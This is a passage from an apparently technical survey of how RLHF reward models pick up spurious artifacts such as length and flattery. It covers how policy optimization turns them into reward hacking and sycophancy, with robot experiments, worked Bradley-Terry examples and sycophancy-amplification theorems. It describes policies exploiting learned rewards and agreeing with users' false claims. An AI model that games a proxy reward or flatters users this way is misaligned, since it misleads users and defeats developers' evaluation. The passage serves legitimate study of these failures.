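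Here $\Delta u$ is the difference in utility between the replies, $\Delta a$ is the difference in the artifact, and $\gamma$ is the artifact's influence on annotators. Let $\hat\gamma$ be the weight the reward model learns to put on the artifact.

In misattribution, length has no effect on the label ($\gamma = 0$), but the reward model learns a positive effect ($\hat\gamma > 0$). The participant who preferred GPT-4's reply about the South African president may have cared only that it named the right person, while a reward model trained on that choice attributes part of the preference to the reply's length. With biased labels, the arrow from length to the label is real ($\gamma > 0$), and a reward model with $\hat\gamma = \gamma$ predicts the labels as well as any model could. Length is then spurious only relative to what the label was meant to record.

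More data can correct a misattribution if it includes pairs in which the longer response isn't better, because any weight on length then makes the predictions worse. If the labels are biased, more labels from the same annotators will reinforce the weight on length. Wang and colleagues class spurious correlations in general as irreducible error, which more data can't remove. That is right for biased labels but not for misattribution.

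The published graphs don't all explain the same outcome. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, divides the contents of a prompt and reply into causal factors and non-causal ones, such as length. In its graph, both kinds have arrows to the *predicted* reward, but the non-causal factors don't influence the true reward.

| Graph | Outcome it explains | Situation it describes |
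|---|---|---|
| RRM without the arrow from $A$ to $C$ | Annotator's label | Unbiased labels, so any reliance on $A$ is misattribution |
| RRM with that arrow | Annotator's label | Biased labels |
| CARP | Reward model's score | Either, since the graph has no label |
| Wang and colleagues | Annotator's label | Biased labels |
| *Factored Causal Representation Learning* | Reward model's score | Most naturally misattribution, though biased labels could produce the same arrow |

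Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary reward-model training can't always distinguish the two versions of their graph. They also write of eliminating the arrow from $A$ to $C$, but if annotators favoured long replies when choosing, nothing done afterwards can change that. Instead, they add new labelled examples so that the label depends less on the artifact in the enlarged dataset.

Lu and colleagues redraw Liu and colleagues' RRM graph for comparison, replacing the label with the reward model. The redrawn graph shows why a model scored a reply highly rather than why people chose it.

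### When people knowingly prefer flattery

Some people prefer a flattering reply even when they know it flatters them. Their labels accurately record what they like, so it is unclear whether flattery biases these labels or is part of the "true preference" behind them.

Choices alone can't distinguish a person with a weakness for flattery from a person who values it. In the equation above, let $a$ stand for flattery, and define a new utility $u' = u + \gamma a$ that counts flattery as something of value. Replacing $u$ with $u'$ and removing the separate artifact term leaves the probabilities for every pair unchanged.

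The division between utility and artifact therefore has to come from outside the data. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave the analyst to judge each case. Wang and colleagues say their method learns "true" causality, but they explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes is true.

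A developer has to decide what the labels are meant to measure. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants gave high ratings to sycophantic advice. There was nothing wrong with those ratings as a record of satisfaction, but flattery probably biased them if they were meant to record how good the advice was.

Flattery can also be the prompt intent. A nervous speaker who asks for a pep talk wants praise, and a balanced list of weaknesses would be a poor reply.

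An annotator may instead pick a persuasive falsehood because they don't recognize it as false. They would presumably have preferred the truth had they known it. The causal graph still has an arrow from persuasiveness to the label, but that effect is spurious by the annotator's own standards, so a developer can correct for it without overruling what the annotator wants.

### Agreement depends on the prompt

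Sycophancy fits the RRM and CARP definitions badly because whether a reply agrees with the user depends on the prompt as well as the reply. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" agrees with a user who has just claimed this but contradicts one who said Canberra.

Agreement depends on the prompt and the reply together, as $S$ does, so it is not a context-free artifact in the RRM sense. If annotators reward agreement with false claims, the graph can represent that influence only as part of the contextual signal, which Liu and colleagues want the reward model to learn. Only the wording of flattery, such as opening with "Great question!", counts as an artifact.

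Lu and colleagues list sycophancy among the artifacts, which they assume to be independent of the prompt. But the effect of sycophancy on the text depends on the view in the prompt, since it produces "Sydney" for one user and "Canberra" for another. This is true even if $Z$ is a general tendency to agree, which a model might have whatever the question. The additive formula doesn't allow for this, because $g(z)$ has to shift the reply in the same way for every prompt. The averaging argument also fails if all the sampled models agree with the user's mistake, since agreement then looks like part of the intent.

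Half of the rewrites in the 300-pair sycophancy test made a reply more sycophantic, but the instructions were to preserve its factual content. The 87.7% result is therefore evidence about how the method handles a flattering style, and only weak evidence about whether it would catch a reply that endorses a false claim.

Wang and colleagues' test of sycophancy also uses a fixed phrase. Each prompt asks a question and adds an answer that the user believes is right but isn't sure about. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen reply 80% of the time and the rejected reply the other 20%. The user's answer is always correct, so the phrase is always true and only tends to appear in the better reply. This tests misattribution, although the paper's graph describes biased labels. It doesn't test whether a reward model would favor replies that agree with a user who is wrong.

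Counterfactual invariance can handle agreement better if the analyst chooses $Z$ well, because $T$ includes the prompt. If $Z$ is the view the user states and the reply is held fixed, a reward model that favors flattery will score "Sydney" higher when the user believes it. But full invariance would be too strict, since a user who is wrong needs a correction, while one who is right may need only a yes. It is more reasonable to require that the accurate reply outscore the inaccurate one whichever view the prompt contains.

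### When the prompt asks for a certain length

If a user asks for 50 words, length is part of the prompt intent. The RRM graph can represent this by assigning the reply's distance from 50 words to $S$, since that distance depends on both the prompt and the reply. The raw word count depends only on the reply, so it belongs to $A$.

Counterfactual invariance is harder to apply when the prompt sets a 50-word limit. If $Z$ is the word count, an invariant reward must give the 50-word and 500-word versions of a reply the same score, so it can't enforce the limit. In the CARP graph, the request is part of $W$ and shifts all replies towards 50 words. But if one reply meets the limit and another has 120 words, the equation attributes the difference to the artifact.

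Most prompts don't state a length, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is often ill-defined. A judge and a model may reasonably differ about how much to write. Stating a length in the instruction removes the ambiguity. The paper also found that changing the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, so adjusting for length afterwards doesn't fully replace knowing what the user wanted.

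Length also matters differently from task to task. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a graph in which the reward depends on features of the prompt, such as its topic or type of task, and on features that the prompt and reply determine together. The paper puts length and style in the second group, even though a reader could judge both from the reply alone, and lets the two groups interact. In its example, the reward peaks at one level of conciseness for summaries and at a lower level for creative writing, so no single weight on length, including zero, can be right for both tasks.

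*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly treats any attribute that improves an answer to one query as spurious for an unrelated query. Bullet points should therefore earn a reward only when the content is relevant. This seems closer to how people use the word "artifact" than any fixed list of features would be, but a person or model has to judge relevance for each prompt.

### Length as a mediator

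Detail takes words, so length may be part of how a better model produces a better answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, draw a graph in which the cause is the model that wrote the reply. One arrow runs directly from the model to the judge's verdict, and another path runs through the length of the reply. They call length an undesirable mediator and try to keep only the direct effect. To do so, they fit

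$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta \ell}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x\right)$$

where $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the tested model and the baseline, $\Delta \ell$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. The last term allows for the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction. Setting $\Delta \ell$ to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate.

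The adjustment makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. Asking one version of GPT-4 to be concise or verbose changed its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the evidence for an improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

Whether the path through length is undesirable depends on why a reply is longer. Suppose a user wants a complete list of possible causes of an error message, and one model names five while another names two. Covering more causes makes the reply both longer and better. Comparing the models at equal length is useful for finding which one says more per word, but it can fail to credit the extra coverage.

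Hu and colleagues traced the effect of length mainly to information, and they count that information as part of quality. They model the quality of a reply as the sum of its desirability, such as being correct and non-toxic, and the amount of information in it. Only the amount of information depends on length.

Invariance can discard useful information. In the product reviews that Veitch and colleagues discuss, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm can't use that detail, even if it would improve predictions on every dataset. Veitch and colleagues therefore distinguish *purely spurious* associations, in which the rest of the text adds no information about the label once one knows $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ doesn't influence, so invariance loses nothing useful. Length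 nearly meets this condition when the user wants one name, but not when the user wants an explanation.

An analyst could instead define $Z$ as the words a reply uses beyond those its content needs. This definition would count filler as an artifact, but not useful facts. It would also require someone to judge which content the user needed, which can't be determined from a word count.

### Refusals

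When a prompt asks for help with something harmful, the best reply may be a refusal, but a reward model trained to follow the literal prompt intent will tend to score refusals lower. Lu and colleagues found that their method can rate refusals as off-topic and dangerous but direct answers as well aligned. They switch off the intent signal for the most extreme pairs, about 7% of the training data for their larger model. Even so, accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 89.73% to 88.24% for that model and from 83.24% to 79.05% for the smaller one.

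They also warn that their score may favour replies that are on topic but false. For example, "Sydney" directly answers a question about Australia's capital, and the question's intent does not rule it out.

A justified refusal can count as part of $S$ in the RRM graph only if $S$ means more than giving the user what they asked for. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add the labeller's objective to the graph as a separate variable. In HH-RLHF, some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and the two groups saw different kinds of prompts. The objective influenced both the prompt and the label, which makes it a confounder.

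Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on data with labels for either objective, some of them synthetic, and gave each model the objective that applied. When every training prompt matched its objective, all three scored just under 55% on new examples that paired a prompt with the other objective, where guessing would give 50%. Mixing the pairings during training raised these scores. Ordinary preference data doesn't record the objective, so they suggest asking users to give reasons for their choices.

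## Why does a reward model learn the artifact when quality is also in the data?

A reward model can learn an artifact because the artifact may predict the labels almost as well as quality does. Only pairs in which the better reply lacks the artifact can separate the two, and a preference dataset may contain few such pairs.

### A thousand pairs

In a new hypothetical set of 1,000 preference pairs, the better reply is longer in 900 pairs and shorter in the other 100. Annotators care only about quality but make mistakes, so they pick the better reply 80% of the time, whatever its length.

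A rule that always picks the better reply matches the label in 800 of the 1,000 pairs, or 80%. A rule that always picks the longer reply makes the same prediction in 900 pairs and matches the label in 720 of them. In the other 100 pairs, the longer reply is the worse one, so the length rule matches the label only in the 20 pairs where the annotator made a mistake. That brings its total to 740, or 74%. The whole difference in accuracy between the two rules comes from those 100 pairs.

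A reward model can also give some weight to each feature. Let $q$ be $+1$ if the first reply is better and $-1$ if the second is, and let $l$ do the same for length. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(\text{first reply wins}) = \sigma(w_q\, q + w_l\, l)$$

In the 900 pairs, $q$ and $l$ are equal, so only the sum $w_q + w_l$ affects the prediction. The best fit sets this sum to $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, which gives the better reply an 80% chance of being preferred. Any split of the 1.39 between quality and length fits these pairs equally well. In the other 100 pairs, the prediction depends on the difference $w_q - w_l$, and its best value is also 1.39. The sum and the difference can both equal 1.39 only if $w_q$ is 1.39 and $w_l$ is 0.

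The next table shows what happens as the exceptions disappear. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated weight on length, which is roughly how far annotators' mistakes will move that estimate from its true value of zero.

| Pairs in which the better reply is longer | Accuracy of the length rule | Pairs that separate the rules | Standard error of the weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
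| 900 | 74% | 100 | 0.13 |
| 950 | 77% | 50 | 0.18 |
| 990 | 79.4% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0 | unlimited |

With 990 overlapping pairs, the fit could easily put 0.4 of the 1.39 on length. Ten times as many pairs would bring the number of exceptions back to 100 and the error back to about 0.13. If all 1,000 pairs overlap, another million of the same kind would not help, because they would contain no exceptions either.

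Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. If the better response is also the longer one in 990 of 1,000 pairs, the weight on length is identified but hard to estimate, and if this is true of all 1,000, the weight is not identified. High accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source doesn't rule out a wrong weight, because those pairs have just as few exceptions.

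In the RRM paper, Liu and colleagues prove a version of this result. Their Proposition 3.1 claims only that ordinary training can't *always* tell whether their graph has an arrow from the artifact $A$ to the label. The proof needs just one case in which the two possibilities are indistinguishable, and it uses perfect correlation between $A$ and the contextual signal $S$, so that $A = bS + c$ with $b > 0$. Leaving out a noise term, suppose the label depends on the signal alone:

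$$P(\text{first reply wins}) = \sigma(\beta S + \alpha)$$

Since $A - bS - c$ is always zero, adding it inside the brackets changes nothing:

$$\sigma(\beta S + \alpha) = \sigma\big((\beta - b)\,S + A + (\alpha - c)\big)$$

The left side gives the artifact no weight and the right side gives it a weight of 1. Both assign the same probability to every pair, so no number of labels can favour one over the other. They would give different scores to a reply that someone had padded without improving it, and policy training tends to produce such replies.

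Perfect correlation is rare in practice. In the roughly 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used for training, the chosen reply was the longer one only about 60% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer reply would fail on about 280,000 pairs, so the data contains plenty of evidence against relying on length alone. Proposition 3.1 shows that the problem can occur, but it doesn't by itself explain why a reward model trained on such data would favour length.

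This explanation may apply better to artifacts that are rare but reliable. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen replies and to none of the rejected ones, so a reply with the added phrase was always the chosen one. They then added the phrase at random to newly sampled replies. Best-of-N selected more replies with the phrase when it used the ordinary reward model than when it used one trained on rebalanced data.

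### Replies that are always on topic

Liu and colleagues also point out that both replies in a training pair are always on topic, because they answer the same prompt. For the question about Australia's capital, no pair contains "Canberra" and a soup recipe. A reward model that ignored the prompt and ranked replies by their artifacts would therefore never lose training accuracy by preferring an off-topic reply.

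The prompt is still useful in training. The padded Canberra reply should lose when the user wants "just the name" and might well win when the user wants a paragraph about the capital. A model that ignores the prompt must get one of these wrong. But ordinary datasets don't usually show the same two replies under two different prompts, so the model can often do well by learning what winning replies tend to look like, without relying much on the prompt.

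### Experiments with a known reward

Nobody knows the true reward behind human preferences about text, so it is hard to check what a reward model has learned. In simulated robot tasks, a programmer writes the true reward, so researchers can compare the learned reward with it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used such tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, for what they describe as the first systematic study of causal confusion in reward learning.

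They recorded robots acting with varying randomness, from expert to entirely random, and used the true reward to label which of two recordings was better. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 comparisons, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

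| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the problem was the reward model rather than the policy training.

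The feeding task shows how a reward model can learn the wrong feature when the data contains few counterexamples. Most of the recorded robots approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon closer to the mouth also moves it towards the back of the head. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the policy trained on it carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Recordings with the spoon behind the head would have separated the two, but there were few.

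In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The reward model also received irrelevant inputs such as the arm's speed, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. Speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the recordings, and the new policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, because there the reward model had misused a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

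Label noise made the resulting policies far worse, even though test accuracy stayed high and the simulated annotators, who followed the Bradley-Terry model, mislabelled fewer than 3% of the comparisons. One set of reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had seen less data. The thousand-pair example suggests why noise has this effect. If annotators never erred, a single exception would refute the length rule, but when they do err, a reward model can fit the rule and leave a few exceptions as labelling errors.

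More data had mixed effects. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3%. The largest dataset was less varied than its size suggests, because it paired just 324 recordings in every possible way. By contrast, for a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the reward model was clearly wrong only with the smallest dataset.

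In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study the same failure when all comparisons come from a fixed set of recordings. In what they call *reward confusion*, the true reward depends on one feature, but the reward model wrongly uses another that is highly correlated with it in the training data.

The six test tasks take place on a small grid. In three of them, an agent has to reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If an agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, its water becomes still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a misleading property in 90% of the training environments. For example, the correct door is usually in the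 upper wall.

Results varied greatly between runs that differed only in random seed. In a task with lava to avoid, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Some runs learned the intended goal and others the spurious one. This would be expected when the data only weakly favour the right explanation, because small chance differences in sampling and initialization can then decide the outcome.

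Chen and colleagues also tried a method that picks the most informative recordings to compare and ranks them. In the lava task, its average return was 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a separate test, 2 of its 25 runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 for standard preference learning, which is suggestive but not strong evidence (p = 0.08). Standard preference learning could catch up with enough data. Some runs still failed with six times as many comparison pairs as the new method used, but with ten times as many, the variation between runs fell to the new method's level. This fits the thousand-pair example as long as some exceptions remain.

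### What preference data would need to contain

The robot and grid experiments show failures in particular datasets. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give general conditions under which preference data support causal conclusions. They compare a prompt $x$ with replies $y$ and $y'$ to a treatment in a medical trial, and the label to its outcome. They write $L(x; y, y')$ for the label a person *would* give this combination, whether or not the person ever sees it.

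Their first assumption, *consistency*, is that the recorded label is the one the person would give to the combination they saw. *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing unrecorded influences both which texts a person sees and how that person judges them. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing. Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x,\, Y = y,\, Y' = y']$$

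The left side is the average label people would give if someone showed them this combination, and the right side is the average label in the data. The equation turns an observed association into a causal effect.

Positivity for whole replies doesn't help with text, because any dataset is missing nearly every possible reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. *Latent sufficiency* means the reward depends on the text only through a set of features, such as topic, correctness and conciseness. *Latent positivity* means every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. If both hold, a reward model could predict the label for a new reply from other replies with the same features.

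If all 1,000 better replies are longer, latent positivity fails because the data contains no short, better replies. It holds if only 900 are longer, but the overlap is still limited. For example, complete replies are rarely succinct, so a dataset may contain little evidence about replies that are both complete and succinct.

They give a formula for how quickly the useful pairs disappear. Suppose two features both affect the reward and the differences between replies follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The share of pairs in which the features favour different replies is

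$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This is 50% at $\rho = 0$, about 30% at $\rho = 0.6$ and 14% at $\rho = 0.9$. The 10% in the thousand-pair example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95.

One experiment tested the effect of correlation using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. The true reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and the reward models were trained on 15,000 pairs without access to either score. As the correlation between the scores rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the scores favoured different replies, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

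These conflicting pairs seem to be harder to begin with, since accuracy was lower on them even without correlation in training. Only the further fall of about 7 points is due to the correlation. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, and accuracy on the conflicting pairs had already fallen to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this is a statistical problem and not a failure of identification, because some conflicting pairs remained in training and unlimited data would in principle be enough.

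Unconfoundedness can fail when the people who judge replies also write the prompts. In one example, medical experts tend to ask specialized questions, receive replies full of jargon, and like such replies more than other people do. The data then contain few judgments of jargon from people without medical training, so a reward model may infer that jargon is good on medical topics rather than good for medical experts. In principle, this can be fixed by recording who is judging and comparing judgments within each group of people, but each group must then see a wide enough range of prompts.

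Their HH-RLHF experiment had the same structure, with the labeller's objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) as the confounder. It compared three reward models. The plain model took the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model computed one shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each objective. An adversarial version of the two-headed model also trained the representation so that a second network could not guess the objective from it. The table gives each model's accuracy on examples that paired a prompt with the other objective.

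| Training examples whose prompt matched the objective | Plain | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no mismatched examples in training, the more elaborate designs did no better than the plain one. When 10% of the 30,000 training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model scored 3 points higher than the plain one. A better design can thus help a model learn more from a few mismatched examples.

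Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore argue for changing how developers collect preferences. Their ideal is a controlled experiment that assigns prompts and replies at random to a representative group of people. Randomly assigned prompts break the link between what people want and what they ask, but don't separate length from quality if the better replies are still nearly always longer. To separate the two, they propose generating counterfactual pairs and choosing comparisons where the reward model is most uncertain. They don't test these proposals in the paper, and their assumptions are sufficient for causal conclusions but not strictly necessary. Data from several sources, for instance, might allow such conclusions under weaker assumptions.

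### When quality is harder to detect than length

The thousand-pair calculation assumed that the reward model could always identify the better reply. A real model has to infer this from the text and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that it identifies the better reply 70% of the time, regardless of which reply is longer, and that there are still 900 overlapping pairs.

Predicting the label from this judgment gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, while the length rule gets 74%. When the model judges the shorter reply better, the longer one is in fact better 79% of the time, so the most accurate prediction is to go with length whenever the two conflict. More data of the same kind wouldn't change this. The data already contain enough exceptions to separate the effect of length from that of true quality, and annotators don't favour length at all. Length still improves predictions because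 it makes up for the model's poor judgment.

Tien and colleagues found something similar when they removed the inputs about the food's location in Feeding. The success rate after training on the learned reward fell from 97% to 4%, and the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The learned reward had put more weight on the remaining features, including some irrelevant ones. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

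A network may also favour the easier feature even when it could learn the harder one. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in training but fails elsewhere. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found a "simplicity bias" in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps. These networks learn simple functions that explain the data first and more complex ones later.

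Length is usually a simpler function of a reply than correctness is. In the thousand-pair example, learning length alone gives 62% of the loss reduction that learning quality would. With 990 overlapping pairs, it gives 96%. Once the model has learned length, learning quality reduces the loss only a little further, and training may stop before the model learns it.

Tien and colleagues suspect that a reward model tends to pick up consistent correlations involving a few variables instead of a relation among many. Their Itch Scratching task offers some evidence for this. The reward model had enough information to recognize a scratch, but only by combining the tool's position, its previous position and the force applied. More data and a larger network didn't solve the problem, but performance rose sharply when they added one input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the spot. They didn't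 test their explanation separately, and their networks were tiny compared with a language model, which may already have a good internal measure of correctness before it sees any preference data.

### What the model brings from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it already has associations from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Christian and colleagues looked for these associations in one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. The same developer had used the same preference data to build one on Meta's Llama, which scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

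An extended test covered 10 leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, using psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement and about relationships. For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and relationship words lower. The underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before any instruction or preference training.

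Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from one small Llama and one small Gemma model, using identical data and settings to rule out differences in how developers had trained the existing ones. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Across datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between existing Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The training method for those existing models is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

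These persistent differences can't come from the preference labels, which were the same for both base models. They make sense if preference data leave some scores largely undetermined, because the starting model then has more influence over those scores. In the thousand-pair example without exceptions, every split of weight between length and quality fits the data equally well, so the split would depend on the starting model and the order in which it learns features. But Christian and colleagues measured values expressed in single words, not length or formatting, so their experiments don't show how much of a reward model's preference for long replies comes from pretraining.

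## How does policy training turn a learned correlation into reward hacking?

Policy training turns a learned correlation into reward hacking by changing why replies have the artifact. In the labelled data, a reply may be long because a strong model wrote it or because the question needed a long answer. After training, a reply may be long only because long replies score well. Length is then no longer a good sign of quality, but the reward model still scores replies as if it were.

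### Setting the artifact directly

In the hypothetical set of 1,000 preference pairs, the better reply was the longer one 900 times. Someone who guessed the better reply from length alone would be right 90% of the time. Now suppose that someone takes one of the two replies at random and pads it until it is the longer one. If the padding neither helps nor harms, that reply has only a 50% chance of being the better one:

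$$P(\text{better} \mid \text{longer}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{better} \mid do(\text{longer})) = 0.5$$

A reward model that relies on length gives the padded reply credit based on the 90%, which no longer applies.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The variant that fits here is *causal Goodhart*. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it as a non-causal relationship between proxy and goal, where changing one may fail to change the other. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no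 better.

Best-of-N only selects among replies, but it can also break the association between an artifact and quality. Suppose length correlated with quality in the preference data only because strong models wrote the longer replies. All N samples come from a single model, so length may be unrelated to quality among them, in which case choosing the longest doesn't improve quality. If this model's longer samples are more complete, choosing them does help, at least until they become longer than anyone wants. The effect of best-of-N therefore depends on how the artifact relates to quality among the policy's own replies to one prompt.

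*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that a learning agent needs a causal model to separate the effects of its own actions from effects with other causes. An agent that received the true reward could find out by trial and error that padding its answers gains nothing. In RLHF, however, the reward usually comes from a fixed reward model, and padding raises that model's score, so more training reinforces the padding.

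### How a small bonus becomes a large change in behaviour

Suppose a user makes a false claim and the reference policy agrees with it 20% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, all else equal. Under the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the optimized policy agrees 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, it agrees 93% of the time.

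The starting rate matters as well:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Agrees 1% of the time at first | Agrees 20% at first | Agrees 50% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 40% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 93% | 98% |

These changes require little KL divergence. Raising the rate of agreement from 20% to 93% takes about 1.3 nats, roughly as much as keeping the best of eight or nine samples. Even a policy that always agreed would be only 1.6 nats from the reference policy if nothing else about its replies changed. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter behaviour with little KL divergence. A limit on KL divergence therefore protects much better against replies the reference policy almost never writes than against undesirable behaviour it already shows.

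A learned preference for agreement increases sycophancy only if it outweighs what the reward model has learned about accuracy. For example, if the reward model adds one point for agreeing with the user and 1.5 points for accurately correcting them, the correction scores half a point higher, and training with $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 8%.

### When optimization increases sycophancy

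Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Let $g$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Their Theorem 1 gives the change in the rate of agreement on one prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

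The left side is the optimal policy's rate of agreement minus the reference policy's. On the right, $Z(x)$ is the same normalizing number as before, and the covariance is positive when agreeing replies have a higher average exponential weight than the reference policy's other replies. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty, so $\beta = 2$ in their notation is $\beta = 0.5$ here.) In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the covariance is 1.02 and $Z(x)$ is 2.28. Dividing the covariance by $Z(x)$ gives 0.45, which is the rise in agreement from 20% to 65%.

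Everything on the right side is available before training, so a developer can sample replies from the reference policy, score them, and predict which way the optimal policy will move.

For a behaviour that a reply either has or lacks, the same change equals

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p$ is the reference policy's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting replies. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the reference policy almost always corrects the user, in which case there is little to amplify unless the difference in weights is very large.

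Theorem 2 covers weak optimization, where $\beta$ is large. The exponential is then nearly a straight line, and the comparison reduces to average rewards. If agreeing replies have the higher average reward, a sufficiently small amount of optimization will increase sycophancy. (Over many prompts, the condition is that agreement and reward have a positive covariance on average.)

Strong optimization can have the opposite effect, because the highest-scoring replies dominate the exponential averages. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 10% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With $\beta = 2$, the optimal policy's rate of agreement rises from 20% to 23%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 4%, because the few corrections that score 3 dominate the exponential average. Strong optimization can also produce sycophancy even though corrections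 score better on average, if a few agreeing replies are unusually persuasive and score very highly.

Theorem 3 gives a similar result for Best-of-N, with no approximation to an ideal optimum. It replaces the exponential with the share of the reference policy's replies that score no higher than a given reply, raised to the power $N-1$. As N grows, the outcome depends increasingly on which kind of reply is more common among the highest-scoring replies.

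### From biased labels to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues then ask where the higher reward for agreement comes from. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply directly compare the two kinds. For each such pair, they take the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing reply and convert it to log-odds. The average is their measure of bias:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

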